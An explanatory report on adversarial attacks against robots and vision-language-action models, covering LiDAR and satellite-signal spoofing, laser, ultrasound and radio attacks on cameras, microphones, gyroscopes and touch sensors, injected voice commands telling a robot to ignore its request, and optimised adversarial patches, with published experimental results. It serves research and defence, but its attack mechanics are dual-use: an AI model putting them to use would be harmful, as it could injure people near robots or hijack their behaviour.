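# Adversarial robustness of robots and autonomous systems before wide deployment

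## What does it mean for a robot to withstand attack?

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving acceptably when someone deliberately chooses its inputs or conditions to make it fail. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers found in the 2010s that a small, calculated change to a picture could make an image classifier name the wrong object. It had reached robots by 2017, when Melis and colleagues attacked the vision software of iCub, a child-sized research humanoid. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists no earlier attack in its table of attacks on camera vision.

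Adversarial robustness covers more for a robot than for an image classifier, because a robot takes in light, sound, radio signals, spoken requests, software updates and network traffic, and turns them into movement in places where people live and work. Anyone who can corrupt one of those inputs, or the model and software that process them, may be able to make the robot fail or do harm. This applies to humanoids, robot vacuums and robot lawn mowers, though the harm each can do to a person differs greatly.

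### One task from sensor to motor

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen table. A microphone records the request. Cameras capture the room, often along with a LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance by timing laser pulses), while sensors in the joints measure the position of each limb. Perception software uses these signals to locate the cup, the edges of the table, and anyone in the way. A policy, the rule or model that chooses the robot's next action based on its observations, picks a route and a grasp. A controller converts the chosen movement into motor currents and corrects them many times a second. As the arm moves, the cameras' view changes and the cycle repeats.

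An attacker can enter this chain at several points. In sensor spoofing, the attacker aims light, sound or radio signals at the sensors to make them report something false. An attacker can also change the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on the fridge door that causes the model to make an error even though the camera works perfectly. Months before delivery, someone with access to the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An intruder in the software or the network can bypass perception and send commands to the motors.

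*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers. The bottom layer is the sensors, motors and power supply. The second is the operating system and the middleware that passes messages between programs. The third is the algorithms for perception, planning and control, and the top layer is the cloud services that hold training data and distribute updates. The paper's main observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. For example, a false distance reading from a sensor can lead the planning algorithm to produce a wrong plan, and the motors then drive the robot into a collision.

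Li and colleagues add that the more a machine can do, the more ways there are to attack it. A face-recognition lock exposes little more than its camera. A museum guide robot that converses also exposes its language processing, and a humanoid with arms also exposes its control of objects and its contact with people. A robot with long-term memory and access to online tools can be attacked through those as well.

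The repeating cycle can worsen the effects of an attack or correct them. Feng and colleagues stress that physical dynamics can amplify an error before anything corrects it, so a robot that misjudges one step may already be falling when the next image arrives. But the next image can also help the robot recover. If it briefly mistakes the cup's position, it may adjust its reach. An attacker therefore often has to keep the deception going while the robot moves and its viewpoint and lighting change. Only a closed-loop test, in which each of the robot's actions changes what it senses next, can show whether an error will grow or be corrected.

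### Modular robots and vision-language-action models

In an older, modular robot, perception, planning and control are separate programs, and each produces output an engineer can read. The perception program might list a cup 1.2 metres ahead and a person 0.8 metres to the left. A programmer can then write a rule that rejects any path too close to a person and, if the robot makes a mistake, find out which program caused it.

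A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives RT-1, RT-2, OpenVLA and Octo as examples. Developers train such a model on recorded demonstrations, and it then outputs small movements of the arm and gripper, one at a time, until the task is over. VLAs are attractive because nobody has to write a separate program for cups, towels and door handles. Companies have started to move VLAs out of the laboratory, and the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that the Chinese company Galbot has developed them for industrial work.

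The VLA lacks the readable list in the middle. It represents the person's position only as numbers spread across the network, so a change in the image can alter the movement without producing a statement that a rule could reject. Language also steers the motors, so an attacker could also alter the movement through the wording of a request or text in view.

The contrast is less clear in practice because some systems are hybrids. Liu and colleagues describe systems in which one model interprets the scene, a language model splits the task into steps, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model or a conventional controller moves the arm. A corrupted output can pass from one program to the next at each hand-over. Some systems also include a world model, which learns to predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action. Developers can use it to check an action before the arm moves, but Liu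 and colleagues warn that a corrupted world model can make a dangerous movement look safe.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Ordinary reliability is an average. Let *c* be a condition the robot may meet, such as a particular cup, light level and position of the people in the room. Let *p(c)* be the share of normal use in which that condition occurs, *π* the robot's policy, and *H(π, c)* the harm that follows when a robot with that policy meets that condition. The average harm *R* is then

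*R(π) = Σ p(c) · H(π, c)*, with the sum running over all conditions *c* that occur.

Robustness replaces the average with a maximum. Let *A* be the set of conditions that an attacker can bring about. The worst-case harm *W* is

*W(π, A) = max H(π, c)*, with the maximum running over all conditions *c* in *A*.

A robot with a lower *W* is more robust against *A*. If identical trials have different outcomes, *H* is the average harm across them. The second formula omits the frequency *p(c)* because an attacker can create a rare condition rather than wait for it.

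Suppose a hypothetical robot walks into a person whenever glare at one exact angle hides that person from its camera, which happens once in 100,000 fetches. If a collision is scored as 1 and everything else as 0, average harm is 0.00001, which many buyers would accept. The same robot's worst-case harm is 1 if the attacker has a lamp that reproduces the glare, but 0 if the attacker can only rephrase the request and no phrasing leads to a collision.

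A claim of robustness is therefore meaningless unless it specifies *A* and *H*. Adding conditions to *A* can raise the worst case but never lower it. Any robot is robust if *A* is small enough, and none is robust against an attacker who has a hammer or full control of the motors. The choice of *H* matters just as much. A robot that freezes whenever its camera image looks odd fails every time if harm means failing to deliver a cup, but does well if harm means injuring a person.

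Experiments on robot models often measure an attack by how far it lowers the task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. This rate is easy to compare between laboratories, but a trial in which the robot misses a cup and one in which it hits someone in the face both count as one failure. An attack that makes the robot send video of the living room to a stranger does not change the rate if the robot still completes its task. Commercial claims are even less precise. Counterpoint Research writes that the newest combinations of VLA and world model bring "enhanced robustness in dynamic environments", but it specifies no attacker or measure of harm. In this report's terms, that is a claim about reliability.

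The two quantities also need different evidence. Engineers can estimate an average by sampling normal use, and more trials improve the estimate. Sampling works poorly for a maximum, because a test covers only part of *A* and the worst condition may lie in the rest. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but even a hundred failed attacks prove much less unless there is reason to think the attackers would have found a weak spot if one existed.

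### Who the attacker is

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. The formula leaves open which harm to measure and which set of conditions to consider. The attacker's aim indicates the harm, and the attacker's knowledge, reach and money together determine the conditions. A visitor with a printer and ten minutes in the kitchen can alter the scene but not the training data. A contractor who supplies demonstrations for training can alter that data but not the scene, and may never see the house. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It must state which of these attackers it covers.

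How well a robot withstands attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about its model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the inside of the model and can calculate which small change to an image moves the output furthest. A black-box attacker lacks that access and relies on what can be observed from outside, but can also build an attack on a freely available model and then try it on the robot. An attack that is built on one model and works against another is said to transfer. Transfer matters for robots because many of them share components. Li and colleagues note that weaknesses in a widely used visual encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the system) carry over to everything built on it.

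Much of the published evidence assumes a strong attacker. Of the 29 attacks on camera vision in the table by Li and colleagues, 20 are white-box, and 15 change pixel values in the computer rather than anything in the physical world. Only six are both black-box and physical, the kind a stranger standing in the kitchen could attempt. White-box attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, and they are the right test if the model's weights are public, but their results are not an estimate of what that stranger could do.

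### Safety, security and robustness

In traditional engineering, safety means that faults, such as a worn cable or a software bug, don't injure anyone, while security means that no one takes control without authorisation. Feng and colleagues point out that Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both, and that in robots, failures of safety and security often have similar practical consequences.

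In the cup example, suppose someone aims a laser at the robot's LiDAR so that the scanner no longer registers a person in the robot's path. This is a security failure because an outsider now influences where the robot goes, even though nobody stole a password and encrypting the network traffic would not have helped. If the automatic stop for obstacles relies on the same scanner, it does not trigger, so the protection against injury is lost too. It is also a robustness failure, because the policy receives false data about the room and keeps the robot walking. As Feng and colleagues observe, an unlucky reflection could cause the same error as a deliberate laser pulse. A safety engineer might accept the risk from reflections because they are rare, but that rarity does not protect against an attacker who can cause the error with a laser.

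Feng and colleagues respond with one broad definition of safety that covers random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and badly specified models. That is a reasonable aim for a designer, but it seems better to keep the terms separate when judging evidence, because measuring a fault rate, attempting a break-in and searching for the worst input are different tests, and a robot can pass any one of them and fail the others.

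### What a body adds

A robot can cause physical harm directly, whereas most physical harm from a chatbot's text requires a person to read it and act on it. The robot's mass and speed determine how hard it can hit. Screening the words of an instruction is also a weaker protection for robots. Feng and colleagues note that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a hazardous action. For instance, "put the tea on the shelf" is harmless unless the shelf is above a cot.

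A safe state is a condition a robot can enter on a fault without endangering anyone. For a robot vacuum, stopping without power is a safe state, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. An attacker who can only trigger the humanoid's emergency stop can therefore still hurt someone. A developer can delete a bad answer or restore a database, but Feng and colleagues treat physical actions as typically irreversible, so they list the ability to recover after a failure separately from the ability to resist one.

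A home robot may store images, maps and recordings of the household, and an intruder who controls it can choose where to point its cameras. Remote access is often part of the normal design. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from elsewhere.

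### How many machines

There are still few humanoid robots, and estimates of their number vary. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 were shipped in 2025, according to TechNode (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installed that year, and Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025* gives the market research firm IDC's estimate of about 18,000 shipped. The International Federation of Robotics counts only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, those above 140 centimetres, so differing definitions probably explain part of the variation.

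Humanoid robot shipments clearly grew in 2026. For the first half of the year, Smart Analytics Global counted roughly 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint's total for the first three quarters exceeds 38,000, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). That is more than twice the highest of these firms' counts for all of 2025.

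IDC counted about 20 million household cleaning robots shipped in the first half of 2026, or some 800 for every humanoid it counted in the same period. The total combines 8.94 million in the first quarter, reported in 证券时报's *IDC：第一季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货893.6万台 同比增长36.7%*, and 11.2 million in the second, reported in 每日经济新闻's *机构：二季度全球家用清洁机器人市场出货约1120.5万台 同比增长21.5%* (2026). Robot vacuums made up 7.9 million of the second-quarter shipments, and the category also includes lawn mowers and pool cleaners. Most of these machines are too light to injure an adult by running into one, although a mower's blades can cause injury. For a vacuum, the main concern is usually what it can see and record.

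Few of the humanoids appear to be in homes. According to Counterpoint Research, entertainment, performance, research and data collection made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, service and guidance about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, and the two sets of figures are compatible only if the firms define their categories differently. IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, and the manufacturer AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one theme-park group by the end of the year. By Counterpoint's figures, AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three quarters of all humanoids in the first half, so a flaw common to one maker's products could affect thousands of machines at once.

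## How can an attacker deceive a robot's sensors?

A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the arrival time of a light pulse or the vibration of a membrane, and software uses it to infer what is around the robot. In sensor spoofing, an attacker supplies that quantity from another source, and the software processes the false reading as it would a true one. *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents* (2025) distinguishes attacks that make a sensor unavailable from attacks that produce false measurements and so divert the robot from its task. By then, researchers had shown that motion sensors, LiDAR, radar and satellite navigation are vulnerable.

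Much of the research on attacking robots focuses on their sensors. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) records 58 attacks, 29 of which begin with a distorted observation or sensor signal, although that count also includes altered pixels and printed patches.

### False distances from LiDAR and depth cameras

If *t* is the delay between a LiDAR's laser pulse and its echo, and *c* the speed of light, the distance *d* to the object is

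*d = c · t / 2*

The formula halves the result because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, so the echo from a person 3 metres away returns after 20 nanoseconds. If an attacker's pulse reaches the receiver 66.7 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fired, enough time for light to travel 20 metres, a false object appears 10 metres away over empty floor. A timing error of one nanosecond moves that object by 15 centimetres, so an attacker who wants to draw a convincing wall has to know when the LiDAR fires and in which direction it points at that moment.

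Erasing an object takes less precision than faking one. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which proposes a more resistant LiDAR chip, describes how an attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses that mask the real echo, so the point disappears from the scan. Erasure tends to be more dangerous than adding a false wall, which usually makes a robot stop or take a detour.

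Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In a method called scan matching, the software compares each new scan with earlier ones and calculates which movement of the robot would make the walls line up. Earlier attacks on this step inserted a stationary false wall, which rarely worked in rooms and streets with many real corners because the true points outweighed the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the false wall a flat or L-shaped outline, so that all its points shift the position estimate in one direction, and slides the wall towards and away from the robot. The wall has to move in steps just small enough to pass, because matching software discards points that jump too far between scans.

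In simulations on recordings from a university campus, the stationary wall produced a position error of at least 3 metres in 22.8% of trials, and the moving wall in 87.2%. The team then aimed a real laser at a LiDAR and motion sensor on a rig resembling a small mobile robot, indoors. Three widely used localisation programs went wrong in nearly every run, but the runs were repeated calculations with different random seeds on each recorded data set, not a hundred separate physical attacks. Two of the three programs also use the motion sensor's data, so a second sensor alone was not enough protection. The rig did not steer by the false position, so the experiment demonstrates a large localisation error but not a collision.

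The attacker in this experiment must place a device along the route, have a clear line from the laser to the LiDAR, and know the route and the LiDAR model, but doesn't need access to the robot's software. A camera and a motorised turntable kept the laser on target. How close the attacker must be depends on the equipment. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of robots built on large pretrained models, cites a long-range attack that hid objects from a vehicle at realistic driving speeds. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported position errors of 4.2 metres or more in localisation systems for self-driving vehicles. These methods work less well on newer LiDARs that vary the timing of their pulses.

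Many robots measure depth with two cameras. An object appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the difference is larger when the object is closer. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. The depth image then showed a dense false surface much nearer to the camera than the real one. The attacker must touch the robot once, but needs no electronics and does not have to be present afterwards. A false surface could matter for a walking robot even with nobody nearby, since the robot may use the depth image to decide where to place its feet.

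### Counterfeit satellite signals

Satellite navigation also measures distance by timing a signal, but the signal travels only one way. Each satellite broadcasts the time it sent its signal, and the receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. The signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with copies whose timing is slightly wrong.

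An extra delay of 100 nanoseconds in one satellite's signal adds about 30 metres to the receiver's calculated distance from that satellite. If the attacker delayed every signal equally, the receiver would treat the delay as an error in its own clock, and its calculated position would not change. The attacker must therefore give the counterfeit signals different delays, chosen so that the resulting distances all match one false position.

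To fake satellite positioning signals, an attacker needs a transmitter within radio range, but not a view of the robot's cameras or any knowledge of its model. Feng and colleagues warn that the resulting position errors can lead to unsafe navigation or a collision if nothing detects them. The risk is greatest for machines that navigate outdoors, such as delivery robots and some lawn mowers, because robot vacuums and humanoids in kitchens make little use of satellite positioning.

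### Light, radio interference and sound against cameras

A strong laser aimed at a camera saturates the light-sensitive chip, as the sun does when it shines into a lens, and the objects in the image disappear. A projector can add a picture to the scene or shine one straight into the lens, leaving the real objects partly visible. Even a plain lamp may be enough, since *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found that a simple spotlight could easily disrupt a small VLA in simulation.

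Other attacks exploit how a camera reads out its image. Many cameras record the rows of a picture one after another, so a laser that flickers quickly enough lights only some rows and leaves coloured stripes. Electromagnetic interference, which is radio energy that leaks into a circuit, can disturb the connection that carries the rows to the processor. If some rows are lost, the software assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow. If the interference corrupts the memory addresses, the software can join parts of different frames and leave out a section of the scene.

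An attacker can use sound to blur a camera's picture. Some cameras contain a motion sensor to compensate for shaking. Ultrasound at the right pitch makes this sensor register false movement, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for shaking that never happened.

Lasers need a clear path to the lens, while a projector can also work by lighting the objects in view. Radio interference and ultrasound can come from outside the camera's field of view, but their effect weakens with distance. An attacker doesn't need to know the inner details of the robot's model for any of these attacks. Knowing the type of camera helps an attacker cause the stripes, missing rows and blur, because these depend on the camera's electronics.

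### Sound and the sense of balance

The gyroscope in a phone, camera or robot is usually a chip with a tiny vibrating mass inside. When the chip turns, the mass shifts sideways, and the electronics convert that shift into a rate of rotation. The structure vibrates most readily at a certain pitch, and loud sound near that pitch can shake it enough to register as rotation.

*Banshee* (2026) used sound to attack a gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a camera steady. The sound made the gimbal's gyroscope resonate, so the stabiliser compensated for motion that was not there and gradually turned the camera away. The researchers first measured how the gimbal responded to different sounds. During the attack, they also had to estimate when its electronics sampled the gyroscope, because the direction of the false motion depends on that timing. An attacker therefore needs to study the device beforehand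 and bring a loudspeaker within effective range, but does not necessarily have to be in the camera's view.

A gyroscope also helps a legged robot stay upright. Suppose a humanoid's gyroscope falsely reports that the body is tipping to the left at 5 degrees per second. After one second, the robot's estimate of its tilt is wrong by 5 degrees, and the controller leans the body 5 degrees to the right. If the centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground, it moves about 6 centimetres sideways. If the robot is standing on one leg, that is past the edge of a foot 10 centimetres wide. However, the controller also uses joint sensors and accelerometers, which sense the direction of gravity, and these may correct the error before it grows so large.

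No published experiment appears to have used sound to make a walking robot lose its balance. The closest evidence comes from software attacks. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Shi and colleagues used small, carefully chosen sequences of disturbances to make learned walking controllers fail, including ones used on the four-legged robot ANYmal. They manipulated the robot's commands, the observations its controller received and the physical pushes on its body, and the combination succeeded in cases where a single type of disturbance did not. This suggests that corrupting the balance sensor alone may not be enough to topple a robot with a good controller. The survey adds that a robot is easiest to unbalance at moments in its stride when fewer feet support it, and that an attacker could recognise those moments on video. Humanoids spend part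 of an ordinary step on one foot, so sound attacks deserve a physical test on them too.

### Inaudible speech and false touch

An attacker can speak to a robot without anyone in the room hearing it, because microphones and amplifiers are not perfectly linear. Besides the incoming signal *s*, their output contains a small part proportional to *s²*. Suppose the attacker plays an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f* and lets its strength *a* rise and fall with a recorded voice. Then *s = a · cos(2πft)*, and

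*s² = a²/2 + (a²/2) · cos(4πft)*

The last term oscillates so fast that the microphone's filter removes it. This leaves *a²/2*, which follows the recorded voice, so the speech recogniser receives words that nobody heard. Loud enough ultrasonic noise drowns out the real speaker. A laser shone on the microphone can also insert words if its brightness varies with the voice. The laser needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, while the ultrasound source must be fairly close because air absorbs ultrasound. In both cases the attacker has to know what sort of command the robot will obey, but not how its model works.

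The same arithmetic explains an attack on touch sensors. If *a* is constant, so is *a²/2*, so steady radio interference adds a steady error to an amplifier's output, and a filter that blocks fast signals does not remove it. *GhostTac* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this effect on 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers, including five in two commercial robot hands. The attack could push the readings of all 15 up or down, and could disable 13 of them.

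Some of the false readings were so large that a simple plausibility check ought to reject them, including a load equivalent to about 173 kilograms on one array. But the attack also works with much smaller errors. Shifting each sensing point by only about 20 grams on average was enough to make a hand visibly squeeze a plastic bottle, and 7 grams made it let go.

Wang and colleagues mounted a robot hand on a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, with a controller that kept the measured grip force within limits. When interference made the reading too low, the hand tightened its grip until it deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. The hand dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device when the reading was too high. Each type of attack worked in all ten trials. The interference also kept the robot from detecting real slipping and made it detect slipping in an object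 that was not moving.

The effect disappeared within tens of centimetres in most settings when the team used a compact antenna, but a special high-gain antenna let them squeeze a bottle from 3 metres away. In other tests, the attack worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall. An attacker would not need line of sight, but would need strong radio equipment and an identical sensor to work out the right signal.

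*PhantomTac* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the radio transmitter with magnets thin enough to hide under a sticker. The attack targets touch sensors with a magnet in a soft layer above several magnetic-field detectors. Pressure moves the magnet, and the sensor converts the change in the field into a force reading. Such sensors can subtract the readings of neighbouring detectors to cancel interference from the Earth's field and household electronics, because a distant source affects all the detectors almost equally. But a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance, so a small magnet a few millimetres away affects each detector differently, and the subtraction does not cancel it.

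A small robot arm picked up a paper box without damage in 20 of 20 normal trials. A tag that added a false force made the gripper stop closing too early and drop the box. A tag that subtracted force made the gripper keep closing until it crushed the box. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the gripper touched the box within 8 millimetres of the intended spot. The team also attacked a Unitree G1 humanoid with a touch sensor on the back of its hand, meant to detect contact before the robot broke a fragile object such as a vase.

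To use PhantomTac, an attacker must know the sensor's make and model and have brief access to the object, for instance in a parcel depot, but can then leave. The tag must almost touch the sensor, which limits the attack to objects the robot is likely to touch in a predictable place.

### Eight attacks on four robot models

Most of these experiments attack one sensor and the fairly simple program that processes its data. In *Phantom Menace*, a Zhejiang University study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested how false camera images and false speech affect VLAs. They tried six camera attacks and two microphone attacks on four models: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, and the related models π0 and π0-fast.

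The team first attacked real cameras and microphones or drew on published descriptions of such attacks, then reproduced the effects in the simulator Libero. To imitate a blinding laser, for example, it blended a recorded laser pattern into each image with a weight of up to 90%. Libero has four suites of tasks, which vary object position, object type, goal, and task length. For the physical tests, the team trained the models on one hour of recorded demonstrations and had a Franka arm pick up and place a block. One camera faced the table and another was mounted on the gripper.

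The table shows the lowest and highest task success rates across the four simulated suites, with camera attacks at their strongest setting, followed by the number of successes in ten trials on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–88%; 5/10 | 95–98%; 8/10 | 85–99%; 10/10 | 60–97%; 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0/10 | 6–88%; 0/10 | 24–78%; 0/10 | 36–85%; 0/10 |
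| Projected light | 11–67%; 0/10 | 81–98%; 1/10 | 77–98%; 1/10 | 59–98%; 0/10 |
| Laser colour stripes | 0–12%; 0/10 | 52–95%; 0/10 | 40–96%; 3/10 | 51–94%; 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 16–65%; 0/10 | 90–99%; 0/10 | 81–99%; 6/10 | 54–99%; 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 0–8%; 0/10 | 27–96%; 0/10 | 45–95%; 0/10 | 48–95%; 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0/10 | 9–91%; 0/10 | 31–83%; 1/10 | 41–96%; 0/10 |
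| Ultrasonic noise | 0%; 0/10 | 10–98%; 7/10 | 5–28%; 0/10 | 7–65%; 3/10 |
| Voice spoofing | 28–78%; 3/10 | 0–7%; 0/10 | 57–92%; 9/10 | 64–98%; 9/10 |

In simulation, OpenVLA was by far the weakest against camera attacks. Lu and colleagues attribute the other three models' better results to their use of several cameras and, for OpenVLA-OFT, also to data on the arm's position. They suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which actions go with which surroundings and instructions. If so, those models relied partly on memorised actions, which work only while objects are where they were in training.

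The team also argues that blinding, truncation and blur do the most damage because they remove the objects from view, while stripes and projected pictures leave them recognisable. Most of the simulated results fit this explanation, but the real arm succeeded in only two of 40 trials under projected light, which was nearly as damaging as blinding.

The physical results were much worse overall. Without an attack, the four models completed 33 of 40 trials. Under the six camera attacks, they completed 12 of 240, and π0 accounted for 11 of those. For π0 and π0-fast, it is hard to accept the "strong alignment" that Lu and colleagues see between simulation and reality. With truncated images, π0 succeeded in 45 to 95% of simulated trials but in none of the ten on the physical arm. Under every camera attack, π0-fast succeeded in at least 36% of simulated trials, but it failed all 60 physical trials.

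The simulated attacks may have been too mild. For example, the extended version of the paper, *Phantom Menace* (2025), shows that the simulated laser stripes cover only the middle third of the image. The physical training data were also limited to one hour, which may have made the models less able to cope with the attacks. With ten trials per attack, a robot with a true success rate of 25% would fail all ten about once in 18 times, so chance could explain a single score of zero but not the whole pattern.

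The models ranked differently under microphone attacks. In the voice spoofing attack, the team added a spoken order to ignore the request and not move. OpenVLA-OFT, which was among the stronger models under camera attack in simulation, failed all ten physical trials, while π0 completed nine. Lu and colleagues give two reasons. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have a large language model at their core, and OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that lets the instruction influence how it processes the image. The second reason is more convincing, since π0 also contains a language model. A model that follows instructions closely will also follow an attacker's, and π0 may have seemed resistant partly because its actions depend less on language, which would be a drawback if a user told the robot to stop.

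Ultrasonic noise, which removed the instruction entirely, harmed OpenVLA-OFT most in the suite where the same scene can call for different tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that in the other suites the scene indicates what to do. This does not explain the results for OpenVLA, which failed almost every time in all four suites.

These are black-box attacks, but the researchers found the settings by testing them in simulation on the same four types of model. An outside attacker would need similar models to practise on or a good deal of trial and error. Lu and colleagues do not report how far their equipment was from the arm.

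The attacks made the arm's gripper drop objects, hit its surroundings, pick up the wrong item or move erratically. A successful voice spoof only keeps the arm still, which is probably the least dangerous failure for a fixed arm. The team did not test spoken commands that told the arm to do something harmful.

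## How can an object, a printed patch or a sign mislead a robot's model?

A robot's model can go wrong even when every sensor works perfectly. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimised to make a model behave wrongly when it appears in the camera image. An attacker can leave one on a table, hang it on a wall or wrap it around a ball. Once in place, a patch needs no power or aiming, unlike a laser or a loudspeaker. It also works on an unaltered model, which a backdoor does not. A sign with misleading words is simpler still, because it exploits the model's ability to read.

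### Optimising a pattern

The attacker starts with a loss, a formula that turns the model's behaviour into a single number. To ruin the task, the attacker can measure the distance between the movements the model outputs with and without the patch in view, then look for the pattern that makes this distance as large as possible. To cause a particular movement, the attacker can instead measure how far the model's output is from that movement and look for a pattern that makes this distance small.

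A pattern fitted to one photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves, so the attacker averages over many images. Let *x* be a scene, *v* a combination of viewing angle, lighting and occlusion (objects that partly cover the patch), and *I(x, v, p)* the image the camera would record with the pattern *p* in place. If *π* is the robot's policy and *L* the loss, an attacker who wants to ruin the task maximises

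*F(p) = average of L(π(I(x, v, p)))*, taken over many scenes *x* and conditions *v*.

In a white-box attack, a computer calculates how *F* would change if each cell of the pattern became slightly redder, greener or bluer. It then changes all the cells in the direction that raises *F*, and repeats the process thousands of times. A black-box attacker cannot calculate these effects but can estimate them, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* for the surface of a ball. They ran a simulated robot with a small random pattern added to the ball's texture, then with the same pattern subtracted from it. They used the difference between the two results to decide how to change the texture. The search took about a week on one powerful graphics processor.

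The images used in the averaging have to resemble what a real camera would see. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) inserted their patch into images from a camera overlooking the table and another on the robot's wrist, with the correct perspective for each. Wherever an object stood in front of the patch, they kept the object's pixels. They also varied the patch's rotation, brightness and contrast. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, because smooth patterns survive printing errors and changes in lighting better.

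### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Whether a patch ruins a task depends on how much of each error the robot corrects when it looks again. Let *e(n)* be the gripper's distance from its proper path after *n* steps. Let *d* be the sideways push that the patch causes at each step, and *k* the fraction of the existing error that remains after the policy's correction. In a simplified model,

*e(n+1) = k · e(n) + d*

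Suppose the patch pushes the gripper 1 centimetre at each step and the policy corrects half the existing error, so *k* is 0.5. The error then levels off at 2 centimetres, which might not matter if the cup is wide. If the patch also prevents the policy from detecting the error, *k* is 1, and the gripper is 10 centimetres off after ten steps. *k* can exceed 1 when the gripper drifts into positions missing from the training demonstrations, because the policy's next movement may then increase the error.

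Real errors are less regular, but the results Wang, Han and colleagues report in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) fit this picture. They attacked OpenVLA in Libero with their own patch and three older types. One older type pushed the arm off course only briefly, and the arm usually recovered. The new patch typically changed the direction of movement by 30 to 60 degrees at the first step in Libero's long tasks, and kept diverting the arm after each attempted correction.

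The kind of task mattered too. Tasks in Libero's Spatial suite were harder to disrupt because their movements are short and tightly constrained, so the arm could correct small deviations. In the Long suite, deviations accumulated until the robot often ran out of time. This is a reason for caution about household chores, which tend to have many steps.

### Distraction and adversarial effect

Any unfamiliar object on the table can confuse a robot's model. To show that an optimised pattern caused a fall in the task success rate, experimenters therefore need to test an unoptimised pattern as well, as Liu and colleagues did.

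They optimised a square patch, 25 centimetres wide and made of 2,500 coloured cells, on a policy called FastWAM, with full access to its internals. Their loss maximised the difference the patch made to the numbers inside the network just before it outputs an action. Because this loss doesn't target a particular wrong movement, one pattern could work for many tasks. They made one version that maximised the overall size of the difference (RMS) and another that maximised only the change in direction (cosine).

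The team then placed the patch beneath an object that the robot had to move and ran 400 simulated trials per policy and condition. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which combine a policy with a world model, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are VLAs. The team used only FastWAM to optimise the patch, so the results for the other four show how well the attack transfers. The table gives mean task success rates.

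| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised, RMS | Optimised, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 35.25% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 41.75% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 41.25% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 49.25% | 50% |
| π0 | 93% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 26% |

The cosine patch lowered FastWAM's performance by 63 percentage points. A random patch lowered it by 33, so distraction could account for more than half of the damage. The random patch lowered LaWAM's performance by only about 7 points, and the optimised patterns lowered it by another 50 to 56. Optimisation therefore had a larger effect on LaWAM, which the attackers had never accessed, than on FastWAM, which they had used. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers between policies, but all five policies performed the same simulated tasks, and an attacker who had never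 seen the robot's surroundings would have a harder job.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between tasks. In the Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of trials with the random patch and in 58% or 49% with the optimised ones, depending on the patch, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Object suite, Cosmos Policy completed every trial with the random patch but only 7% or 8% with the optimised ones.

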